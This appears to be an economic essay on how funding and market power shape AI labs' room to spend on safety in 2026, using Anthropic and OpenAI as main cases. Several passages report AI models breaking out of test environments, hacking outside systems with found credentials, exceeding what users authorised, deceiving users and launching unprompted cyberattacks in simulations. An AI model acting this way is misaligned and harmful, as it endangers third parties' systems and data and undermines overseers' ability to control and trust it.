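Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it had delayed pre-training a new base model by more than a month to improve its protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Pre-training is the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from huge amounts of text, and it can take months for the largest models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) gives no date, so it is unclear whether the delay came in 2025, when investors paid for most of Anthropic's costs, or in 2026, when customers paid for nearly all of them.

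Anthropic protects its weights partly out of self-interest. A rival that stole them could sell the same service for less, and Anthropic would bear much of that loss. In the earlier example, Tern hired its first two groups of testers for a similar reason. Outsiders benefit as well, since a thief could remove the safeguards and use the model for attacks. The delay is good evidence that Anthropic will give up a month to protect its main asset, but weaker evidence of what it would give up for people who never pay it.

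Other pauses had more to do with outsiders. Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents it had disclosed in late July, according to Nolan (2026), *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. The prospectus described four models that got into real computer systems during security tests, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. Someone had left the test environment connected to the internet by mistake. One model found a stored password, gained administrator access to another organisation's system and reached an individual's personal data. Anthropic told those affected, suspended some security tests and paused the riskier parts of its training.

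The victims were not customers, but lawsuits and bad publicity could still have cost Anthropic a good deal in the months before its listing. So the pauses do not show whether Anthropic acted out of concern for outsiders or ordinary prudence.

Anthropic's dispute with the US military comes closer to doing so. The company refused to let the government use its models for all lawful purposes, because that would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon designated it a national security risk. Anthropic has since won in one court and lost in another. The people surveillance would harm are not buying Claude, yet the company gave up paying customers over the issue, much as Tern would lose money on its third group of testers.

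Anthropic could easily afford the refusal. Its Pentagon contract had been worth up to $200 million, and its 2025 revenue was $4.59 billion. Investors raised their valuation of the company from $380 billion in February to $965 billion in May, according to SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure*. Revenue was growing so fast that we can infer little from the rise about what investors thought of the refusal, but they cannot have minded it much.

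### OpenAI in 2026, in order

OpenAI is closer to a test case, because it had plenty of money in the spring of 2026 but trouble raising more by November. That year it also stopped some training, withheld a model and postponed its listing. To judge whether tight money influenced those decisions, we first need to know the order of events.

| 2026 | Money | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| March | Raises $122 billion | |
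| June | Files confidential papers for a listing | |
| July | Receives the last of Amazon's $50 billion | Head of safety systems leaves, and safety teams move under a new head of research and safety |
| August | Finance chief tells staff to expect a listing in 2027 | Announces a two-week pause in some training and puts its largest planned run on hold |
| Early September | | Releases GPT-6 Astra |
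| 12 September | Altman rules out a listing in 2026 | Altman gives safety as the reason |
| Late September | | Pauses training of its most advanced models, then withholds GPT-6.1 Astra |
| Early November | Has received $11 billion of the $20 billion it now wants, having first sought $30 billion | |

In July, when money was easiest, OpenAI was reorganising its safety work in a way that worried critics, and Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, was leaving. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, called this the latest in a long line of safety exits and disbanded teams. Chief research officer Mark Chen replied that safety staff needed "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. OpenAI gave much the same defence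 in 2024. The defence may be right, since people who work alongside developers hear about problems sooner, but they may also find it harder to delay a launch that their own boss wants.

That summer, two OpenAI models under test broke out of their isolated environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In response, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company stopped reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks on the models it meant to release next. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller ones. It also moved work to more secure systems, beginning with safety research, and wrote that these measures had brought "great cost and delays".

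OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring requires extra computing equal to roughly 20% of the computing used to run the monitored models (a different 20% from the 2023 pledge). If a quarter of a lab's computing needed such monitoring, its total computing bill would rise by 5%. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing OpenAI used to investigate the hack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. At its third-quarter rate, OpenAI spends $15 million in about an hour and a half. The delay to its research must have cost far more, but nobody outside the company has estimated how much.

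On 28 September OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the company had also paused training of its most advanced models the week before. The new model was better than earlier ones at persisting with difficult tasks, but Saachi Jain, Heidecke's successor, said in a statement that it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within what users had authorised and for telling them what it had done (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). It did worse than its predecessor on tests of alignment (how well a model does what people intend) and deceived users more often.

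Customers would notice these faults. A business whose AI agent exceeded its instructions and then misreported what it did would soon look for another supplier, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to hold the model back. It also had a political reason, because the next day it was to hold its annual developer conference and send Brockman to meet President Trump, and it had just apologised to Australia for being slow to share what it knew about its models' unauthorised access to government websites there. An outsider cannot separate these motives from a concern for safety, and OpenAI's managers may not have needed to separate them either.

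OpenAI gave up an upgrade but kept selling GPT-6 Astra, even though the UK's AI Security Institute published a study on the day of the announcement in which that model misbehaved more often than its predecessors. In simulations it launched unprompted cyberattacks at significantly higher rates, according to AFP's *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026). A month later thezvi was still waiting for the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI had released by early December. OpenAI therefore lost perhaps a month or two of sales of a somewhat better model while rivals were improving theirs.

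### Why OpenAI put off its listing

Altman told Fortune in September that 2026 would be an "ill-advised moment" to go public, given how much OpenAI had to do on safety. *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says* (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026) describes the decision in the same terms. But OpenAI was already leaning toward waiting. When it announced its confidential filing in June, it said a listing might take a while because some of its plans were probably easier to carry out as a private company. In August, Sarah Friar told staff that OpenAI would be public in 2027, or sooner if business kept improving.

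Friar also said OpenAI could wait because the $122 billion it had raised in March "gives us flexibility", according to Financial Express' *Sam Altman calls 2026 an ‘ill-advised moment’ for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027* (2026). A listing would have obliged Amazon to pay the rest of its $50 billion, but Amazon had already done so by the end of July. Postponing therefore cost OpenAI less than it would have in the spring. Safety may well have been a reason too, and a listed company would have had to explain the withheld model to shareholders within weeks. The earlier statements suggest that safety did more to settle the decision to postpone than to prompt it.

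As far as press reports show, the difficulty in raising money came later in the autumn. OpenAI decided to withhold the model while it still held much of what it had raised in the spring, so tight money neither caused the decision nor made it harder.

The causation could run the other way, since a company that stops training and shelves a product gives investors a reason to expect slower growth. Trevor Noren of Sage Road Research, an investment research firm, told the Los Angeles Times that the immediate question about a misbehaving model was whether the company could still grow. Noren was talking about Anthropic, but the worry applies at least as well to OpenAI, which needs the money more. But the investor complaints that reached the press were mostly about OpenAI's price and losses.

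OpenAI seems to have increased its safety spending after a near miss, as Alcoa did after fatal accidents. Money does not explain when OpenAI became cautious, because the company was just as rich in June, before the hack, as in August. But money did let it stop training for a while without worrying about next month's bills.

### Pacing alone or together

Anthropic's public position on slowing down is less clear than OpenAI's. When its shares began trading in November, Amodei promised that the company would take as long as it needed to be confident that its systems were safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he wrote, according to A News. In its prospectus, Anthropic warned the same investors that safety measures might slow its progress compared with competitors and affect its revenue growth. It added that its directors, who must weigh the company's public-benefit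 purpose alongside shareholders' interests, might make decisions that hurt its financial performance.

Those warnings seem to support the promise, but they don't show how much money Anthropic would give up for caution. Companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus so that shareholders can't later sue them for not disclosing it. After a close reading, thezvi concluded that the company had if anything understated its willingness to accept real costs for safety. He also found that it would accept outside evaluators unilaterally, but would adopt the rest of Amodei's plan for pacing AI development only if the whole industry did.

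Amodei's definition of pacing reduces the conflict. He wrote in September that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", only that companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI will not go public in 2026, says Sam Altman* (2026). On that reading, Anthropic has promised to check each model for as long as necessary but has not promised to fall behind. Ten days after calling for a slowdown, it released what it described as its most powerful model yet, according to The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?* The release is consistent with the definition, but it also means that Anthropic had not yet given up anything by making the call.

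The argument against slowing down alone is that rivals would take the lab's customers and build the dangerous systems anyway. Suppose a three-month pause costs a lab 5% of a year's revenue if its rivals pause too, because customers have nowhere better to go, and 25% if it pauses alone. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic's revenue is about $68 billion a year, so it would lose $3.4 billion in the first case and $17 billion in the second. It could cover either loss from its cushion of about $249 billion, so lack of money doesn't stop it from pausing alone. The argument has to rest on the damage to its long-term position, or on the view that a lone pause would do the world little good.

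Some at OpenAI seem more willing to slow down first. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, wrote in September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He expected and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become more common until the industry agreed on safety standards, according to Mint's *OpenAI chief scientist warns future AI could manipulate, bargain with or blackmail*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz took this to mean that OpenAI would hold back on its own when it had to, but would need others to join in (Mowshowitz 2026, *An Alien Mind*). The pauses later that month support his reading so far.

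Critics who have worked at the labs find all this inadequate. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who worked at both companies and resigned from Anthropic in September, warned that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade" and said the leading companies were not doing enough about it. In his September essay, Amodei argued that building AI too fast would be reckless, but that not building it would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments. He also thought companies could compete on safety and still succeed commercially. The disagreement is partly about how large the risk is, which more information about the labs' finances would not settle.

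### Room for caution and pressure to fill it

One view is that capital gives labs room to be cautious. Anthropic delayed a model, OpenAI stopped training, and Safe Superintelligence has sold nothing, and none of them had to fear for its survival as a result. Investors might also pay extra for a careful lab. SAN suggested in June that a high price for Anthropic's shares would be a sign of this. The shares rose by more than 30% on their first day, after Anthropic had listed about 94 pages of risks in its prospectus and admitted a month's delay. Buyers were probably thinking mainly of Anthropic's growth, but the delay did not deter them.

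The other view is that investors supply the money because they expect growth, and that meeting their expectations uses up the slack. SAN also imagined this case, in which OpenAI releases a better chatbot and analysts decide that Anthropic has been too slow. A rough calculation shows how fast Anthropic might have to grow to satisfy investors. On its first day of trading, the market valued Anthropic at about $2 trillion, or 25 times its annualized revenue of $81 billion. If shareholders want a return of 10% a year, the company must be worth $3.2 trillion in five years. If it is then worth ten times its sales, those sales must be about $320 billion, which requires growth of 32% a year.

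Suppose safety work sets Anthropic's growth back by one month every year. After five years its sales would be about 11% lower than planned, and its shares would be worth 11% less today, a loss of about $220 billion. This estimate is too high, because customers would keep buying existing models during a pause. But it shows how a delay that uses little cash can still look very expensive to shareholders.

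Anthropic's outside shareholders cannot do much about it directly. A single special share gives the founders 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, no matter how many new shares the company sells. But outside shareholders can sell their shares, and if that lowers the price, it would hurt employees, whom Anthropic pays partly in stock, and make raising money more expensive.

Anthropic may be under more pressure from its computing contracts than from its shareholders. It owes about $70.7 billion over the twelve months from the end of September, or nearly $6 billion a month, whether or not it is training a model. It signed those contracts because it expected to grow. During a pause it could rent less short-term capacity, or give the idle chips to safety researchers, who could not get enough of them at OpenAI in 2023 and 2024, but it would still owe the monthly payments.

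OpenAI's next decision about whether to withhold a faulty model will be better evidence of what it will give up for safety than its last one. When it withheld a model in September, it had most of a record funding round and no upcoming shareholders' meeting. If it finds a similar fault in 2027, it may be preparing its listing, asking reluctant investors for another $11 billion a quarter, and trying to triple its revenue within the year.

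## Does a lab's freedom to spend come from fundraising or from market power?

OpenAI will probably make that decision with investors' money, since its customers cover less than half of its costs. A lab funded by its customers would face different risks.

Suppose two labs, Alder and Birch, each need $30 billion a year to keep running. Alder has $60 billion from investors and sells $20 billion a year. Birch has no reserve but sells $40 billion a year. Over three years, each can spend a total of $30 billion on work that won't bring in revenue soon, such as safety research.

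If investors then lose interest in AI, Birch carries on as before, while Alder has nothing left after the third year. But if rivals' price cuts reduce both labs' sales by a fifth from the start, Alder can still spend $18 billion over the three years and Birch only $6 billion. Cash therefore protects a lab better than market power does against rivals' price cuts, at least for a while, but market power is more useful when investors pull back.

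### An advance on future profits

Alder's investors put in $60 billion because they hoped it would become a firm like Birch, or a much richer one. So its fundraising depends on market power that it doesn't have yet but might gain.

Suppose Alder needs another $40 billion to finish a model. Investors see a 25% chance that the model will let Alder charge well above cost for years, which would make the company worth $400 billion. Otherwise, they expect its shares to be worthless. Ignoring interest, the company's expected value is $100 billion, so investors who put in $40 billion will want 40% of it.

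Then a rival releases a good, cheap model, and investors decide that success would be worth only $200 billion. Alder has the same customers and sales as the day before, but the average falls to $50 billion. A 40% stake now raises $20 billion instead of $40 billion, and the founders would have to sell 80% of the company to raise the full amount. If success were worth less than $160 billion, the whole company would be worth less than $40 billion, and no new investor would pay for the work.

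Anthropic's valuation seems to contain a large advance of this kind. In May 2026 investors valued it at $965 billion, nearly seven times the $141.1 billion it had raised in total. If anyone could build an equally promising lab for $141 billion, investors should not have valued this one at $965 billion. They were betting on an advantage that a rival couldn't quickly buy, such as a technical lead or customers who stay. Some may just have expected to sell their shares to a more optimistic buyer, as Uber's early investors did.

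These expectations can change much faster than sales. In early October, prospective buyers thought Anthropic might be worth up to $2 trillion, according to The Paypers (2026). They lowered that to between $1.4 and $1.5 trillion after the company briefed them on its finances, then to $1.2 or $1.3 trillion when technology shares fell in November. Anthropic went public at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. At $2 trillion, the same shares would have raised roughly $30 billion more, enough to pay all its costs for five months.

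### What limits the leading labs' prices

Anthropic kept about 66% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 after paying to serve its customers, but it spent nearly all of that on research and other costs. Without the research, it would soon lose customers to better models. A high margin on each sale therefore isn't enough to show market power, because it includes a rent only if money is left after paying for whatever keeps customers from leaving.

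Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also limit what a lab can charge. Suppose a business can run one for $3 a job, and a leading lab's model does the job better, saving the business another $5. The lab can then charge up to $8 a job. If the open model improves until the difference is worth only $2, the lab can charge at most $5, however much it spent on its own model. To charge $8 again, it must spend more to restore its $5 advantage.

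Labs also undercut each other. In October 2026 OpenAI introduced GPT-6.1 Terra, priced 50% below two of its other models, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). OpenAI told investors that cutting the prices of its cheaper models had increased their use, and that more cuts were possible. Whether a price cut pays off depends on costs. If a job sells for $10 and costs $4 to run, halving the price cuts the margin from $6 to $1, so customers must buy six times as much to keep the total margin the same. If the cost also falls to $2, they need to buy only twice as much.

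So far these cuts go against Axios's prediction of price rises, though OpenAI has not yet gone public. The Axios article has the best evidence of market power at a lab. Data from Ramp, which tracks business expenses, showed that Anthropic received most of the AI spending Ramp recorded.

Computing is scarce, and the price of renting Nvidia's H100 chips on a one-year contract rose 60% in a year, according to Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*. This makes open-weight models more expensive to run, so labs can charge more, but much of the extra money goes to the owners of the chips. Some of it comes back when those owners buy shares in labs. Part of the money Anthropic raises from investors therefore comes indirectly from other companies' market power.

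Anthropic's borrowing works in a similar way. The Decoder's *Google moves billions in Anthropic chip risk off its balance sheet* reports that Anthropic couldn't buy the chips it needed because it had no credit rating and banks would not lend it that much. It leased them instead, and Broadcom guaranteed the payments. Google guaranteed leases on data centres that could house its chips, and might owe up to $44 billion if every tenant defaulted. Lenders accept these guarantees because Google and Broadcom have large profits of their own.

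### Who can take the money away

In practice, sources of money differ in how a lab might lose them. State funding belongs in the comparison too, since Chinese cities have already invested in labs.

| Source | Who can withdraw it | How fast | On what conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | Each customer separately | At once, or when a contract ends | A rival offers better value, or the model disappoints |
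| A profitable parent | The parent's chief executive | Days for chips, months for staff | Usually none in writing |
| Outside capital | Investors, but only money they have not yet paid | At the next instalment or funding round | Agreed targets, or lower hopes of profit |
| A state | Ministers, officials or legislators | Overnight by order, or after years of delay | Politics, jobs and security |

A large customer base is the steadiest source of money, because customers rarely all leave in the same month. Anthropic depends on a few large customers more than it would like. Investors can't take back the money it raised by selling shares in November, but one bad month in the market could stop the next sale.

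A state can act quickly, as when President Trump ended federal use of Anthropic's models by order, but it may support a failing firm that it owns for years. Guriev argues in *Soft Budget Constraints and State Capitalism* that the officials who supervise failing state firms prefer to keep them running and gamble on a recovery. Selling or closing a firm would presumably draw attention to the officials' own failure. State ownership might give a lab the most patient money available, but the officials overseeing it would have a reason to hide bad results.

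### Labs inside larger companies

A parent company can fund a lab more generously than any investor, and can change its mind more quickly. Sundar Pichai, who runs Google and its parent Alphabet, said in October that Google DeepMind's most advanced research has first claim on computing, according to EconoTimes' *Google Gives Google DeepMind Compute Priority as 2027 Cloud Capacity Tightens* (2026). This can cost Google's cloud business sales in the short term, a clear case of a company giving up revenue for a lab's long-term work, though Pichai was talking about frontier research in general and not safety.

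The priority doesn't protect every team. Less than two years after Google hired Noam Shazeer back from Character.AI, it cut the computing power of one of his teams in favour of another project, and he soon left for OpenAI. If a famous researcher's team could lose computing power this way, a small safety team probably could too.

Alphabet made an operating profit of $40.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, nearly four times OpenAI's adjusted loss, according to *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026). But its capital spending, mostly for AI, was $51.4 billion, more than the $42.3 billion in cash its business brought in. In June, it announced that it had raised $84.8 billion by selling shares. When it reported the quarter's results, its shares fell by more than 11%.

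Alphabet still had $265.1 billion in cash and securities, according to IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss*. Alphabet expects capital spending of about $300 billion in 2027, or $75 billion a quarter. If its business kept bringing in $42.3 billion a quarter, the reserve would last about two years at that rate of spending. Alphabet is unlikely to run out, because it can build fewer data centres and remain very profitable. OpenAI would still make a loss after a similar cut unless it also gave up much of its research.

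Google may earn less from search, the business that has long paid for DeepMind, as AI improves. Growth in search revenue slowed from 19% in the first quarter to 12% in the third, and some investors fear that people are asking chatbots instead of searching.

Meta spent $2.1 billion more cash than it generated in the third quarter, its first such shortfall in over a decade. According to Business Standard's *Meta eyes record $95 billion equity raise to fund AI infrastructure push* (2026), it plans to sell up to $95 billion of shares, which would cover about eight months of its capital spending. Its chip suppliers Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom may buy up to $5 billion of the shares.

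Meta would raise up to $60 billion by selling new shares without votes, which would keep the company under Mark Zuckerberg's control. Buyers who dislike how Meta spends the money could only sell their shares, so Zuckerberg would have unusual freedom to spend it on safety or anything else.

xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, merged with Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX in February. SpaceX's AI business made an operating profit of $431 million in the third quarter, compared with a $1.7 billion loss a year earlier, according to The Business Times' *SpaceX profit beats estimates on 161% revenue jump*. Grok doesn't explain the change. Most of the unit's $7.6 billion revenue came from renting computers to other developers, including Anthropic and Google, as CNA's *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges* points out.

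The AI unit's capital spending was $16.4 billion, more than twice its revenue. Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet business, couldn't have paid for this either, since its operating profit was $2.4 billion, according to Gulf News' *SpaceX revenue soars 161% in Q3*. SpaceX had gone public in June and was arranging to lease about $40 billion of equipment from an affiliate of the investment firm Apollo.

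xAI therefore depends partly on the success of its rivals. If investors stopped funding Anthropic, SpaceX could lose a large tenant, since Anthropic can largely cancel its agreement at 90 days' notice. Musk would then have spare computers for Grok but less money to run them.

All three parents have profitable businesses outside AI, but they still turned to investors in 2026. At this level of spending, even a rich parent may seek outside capital, but its lab can survive a bad year for fundraising as long as the parent still wants the lab.

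### Too useful to close

Market power can also soften a firm's budget. Segal (1998), in *Monopoly and Soft Budget Constraint*, studies a monopoly that is worth more to the public than it can collect in prices. A government may reasonably subsidise such a firm rather than let it close, and the firm can exploit this.

Maskin gives a simple example. Suppose a monopoly can modernise at no cost and earn a profit of 10, or not modernise and lose 5. The country would still gain 40 from the unmodernised firm's production, mainly because customers value the product far above its price, so the government would pay up to 40 to keep it open. If the two sides bargain and settle on half, the firm gets 20 and has 15 left after its loss. It therefore does better by staying inefficient and asking for help than by modernising.

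In this example, neglect is more profitable than modernising whenever the firm can get more than 37.5% of the 40. Segal finds that the waste can cost society many times more than a monopoly's high prices do. A price cap can make matters worse. If it cut the profit from modernising to 4 and changed nothing else, the threshold would fall to 22.5%.

Competition can remove the temptation to neglect modernising in the hope of a subsidy. Suppose ten firms could serve a market that needs only two, and a firm that modernises is sure of earning at least 3 if few others do. The government pays nothing as long as two firms have modernised. If fewer have, at least eight are hoping for the subsidy, so each has at most a one-in-eight chance of a gain of 15. That chance is worth less than 2 on average, so modernising is better. With only four firms, the chance could be as high as a half, worth 7.5, and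 the argument no longer rules out neglect.

Having many firms helps less if they get into trouble together. Maskin and Xu describe a model by Perotti in which firms expect a mass bailout once enough of them are insolvent, so even those that could reform wait for it. The same danger arises if labs and suppliers drag each other down, as Damodaran describes.

No AI lab is known to have kept its costs high in order to be rescued, and in 2026 none looks irreplaceable, because customers can switch to another lab. If one did become irreplaceable, charging low prices for a valuable service would strengthen its bargaining position for a rescue. The public would lose more if the lab closed, and the lab would give up less profit by letting its costs rise.

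A stock market listing might add to the problem. Maskin and Xu also describe work by Faure-Grimaud, in which a regulator learns from a firm's share price that a project is likely to fail. The regulator can then rescue the project early, and a manager who knows this has no reason to work hard on it. A falling share price usually disciplines managers, but it might reassure those who are sure it will prompt a government rescue.

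### What each answer predicts

If a lab's freedom to spend comes from investors, it should react to events differently from a lab that lives on market power.

| Event | Freedom based on fundraising | Freedom based on market power |
|---|---|---|
| Funding tightens | Long-term work shrinks as the cash runs down | Little changes |
| Rivals cut prices | The lab can match them until investors lower their hopes | Long-term work comes under pressure at once |
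| The lab becomes profitable | Little changes at first | The lab can pay for long-term work itself and turn investors away |

Funding tightened for OpenAI in the autumn of 2026, but the money left from its March funding round would have spared it immediate cuts. It will have to shrink if it doesn't get new funding, because any market power it could plausibly have today would not cover its losses.

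OpenAI's pricing also fits the view that its freedom to spend comes from fundraising. It cut prices while losing more than a dollar for every dollar of sales. Without investors, it would have had to reduce research or computing at the same time. A company with secure market power would have had less reason to cut prices, unless its costs had fallen a great deal.

Anthropic is harder to place. It made its first operating profit in the second quarter of 2026. If its freedom to spend came from market power, it should then have relied less on investors. Instead, it spent slightly more than it earned in the next quarter, and in November it sold shares in the largest stock market debut on record. Revenue from customers covered nearly all its current costs, but it had committed to buying far more computing than that revenue could yet cover. Without those contracts, it could perhaps have funded itself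 from customer revenue at its present size.

Competition has not yet clearly tested Anthropic's prices. Its revenue growth slowed sharply in the third quarter, but that was before OpenAI launched Terra. If rivals forced it to cut its prices by a fifth and it sold no more as a result, its quarterly revenue would fall by about $3.4 billion and its operating loss would rise from $0.6 billion to about $4 billion. Its cash could cover that loss for years. The greater damage would be to its share price if investors took the cut as a sign that high profits would never come, and a lower share price would make it more expensive to raise money again.

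Profitability does not seem to determine which labs slow down. Anthropic and OpenAI both stopped some training in the second half of 2026 after their models broke into outside systems, though one was close to breaking even and the other was losing billions. Both had plenty of cash, and neither has faced such a choice without it.

### Would fewer, richer labs be safer?

Some people who worry about AI would prefer two or three rich labs to a dozen struggling ones. The best argument for this is that three companies can agree to pause together, and check on each other, more easily than twelve can.

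The argument that wealth makes labs safer is weaker. In the studies of airlines and injuries, money mostly improved safety at firms that were short of it, and the largest labs aren't short of money. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI teams belong to far richer companies than Anthropic or OpenAI, yet both got lower grades in the summer 2025 safety index.

Market power gives a lab less freedom to spend if investors have already paid for it. Suppose investors pay $2 trillion for a lab because they expect it to face few rivals, and they want a return of 10% a year. They are counting on roughly $200 billion a year in profit eventually. If the lab earns only that much, any money its managers put into safety reduces the return investors paid for. A lab that gained the same market power unexpectedly would have much more to spare.

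However, managers who raise money by selling shares rather than borrowing can disappoint their investors without going bankrupt. Where founders hold most of the votes, as at Meta and Anthropic, they can spend the profits on safety if they want to. In a concentrated market, safety spending would then depend heavily on what a few people want.

With fewer labs, a government would also find it harder to let one fail. David Sacks's reason for ruling out a federal bailout holds only while other labs could take a failed one's place. If there were only two labs, the government's situation would be much closer to Segal's case. Customers would also have fewer alternatives, so a lab would have less commercial reason to hold back a faulty model.

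A government that accepted a few dominant labs could reduce the danger of rescues by planning to keep the service running without rescuing the owners. In Maskin's example, neglect is profitable because the firm keeps the subsidy. If the state took over the firm and paid the owners nothing, neglect would lose them a profit of 10 and gain them nothing. Schneier and Sanders's nationalisation plan has this feature. It would remove one reason for carelessness, but a rich lab would still need rules or liability to give it a reason to spend money protecting people who are not its customers.
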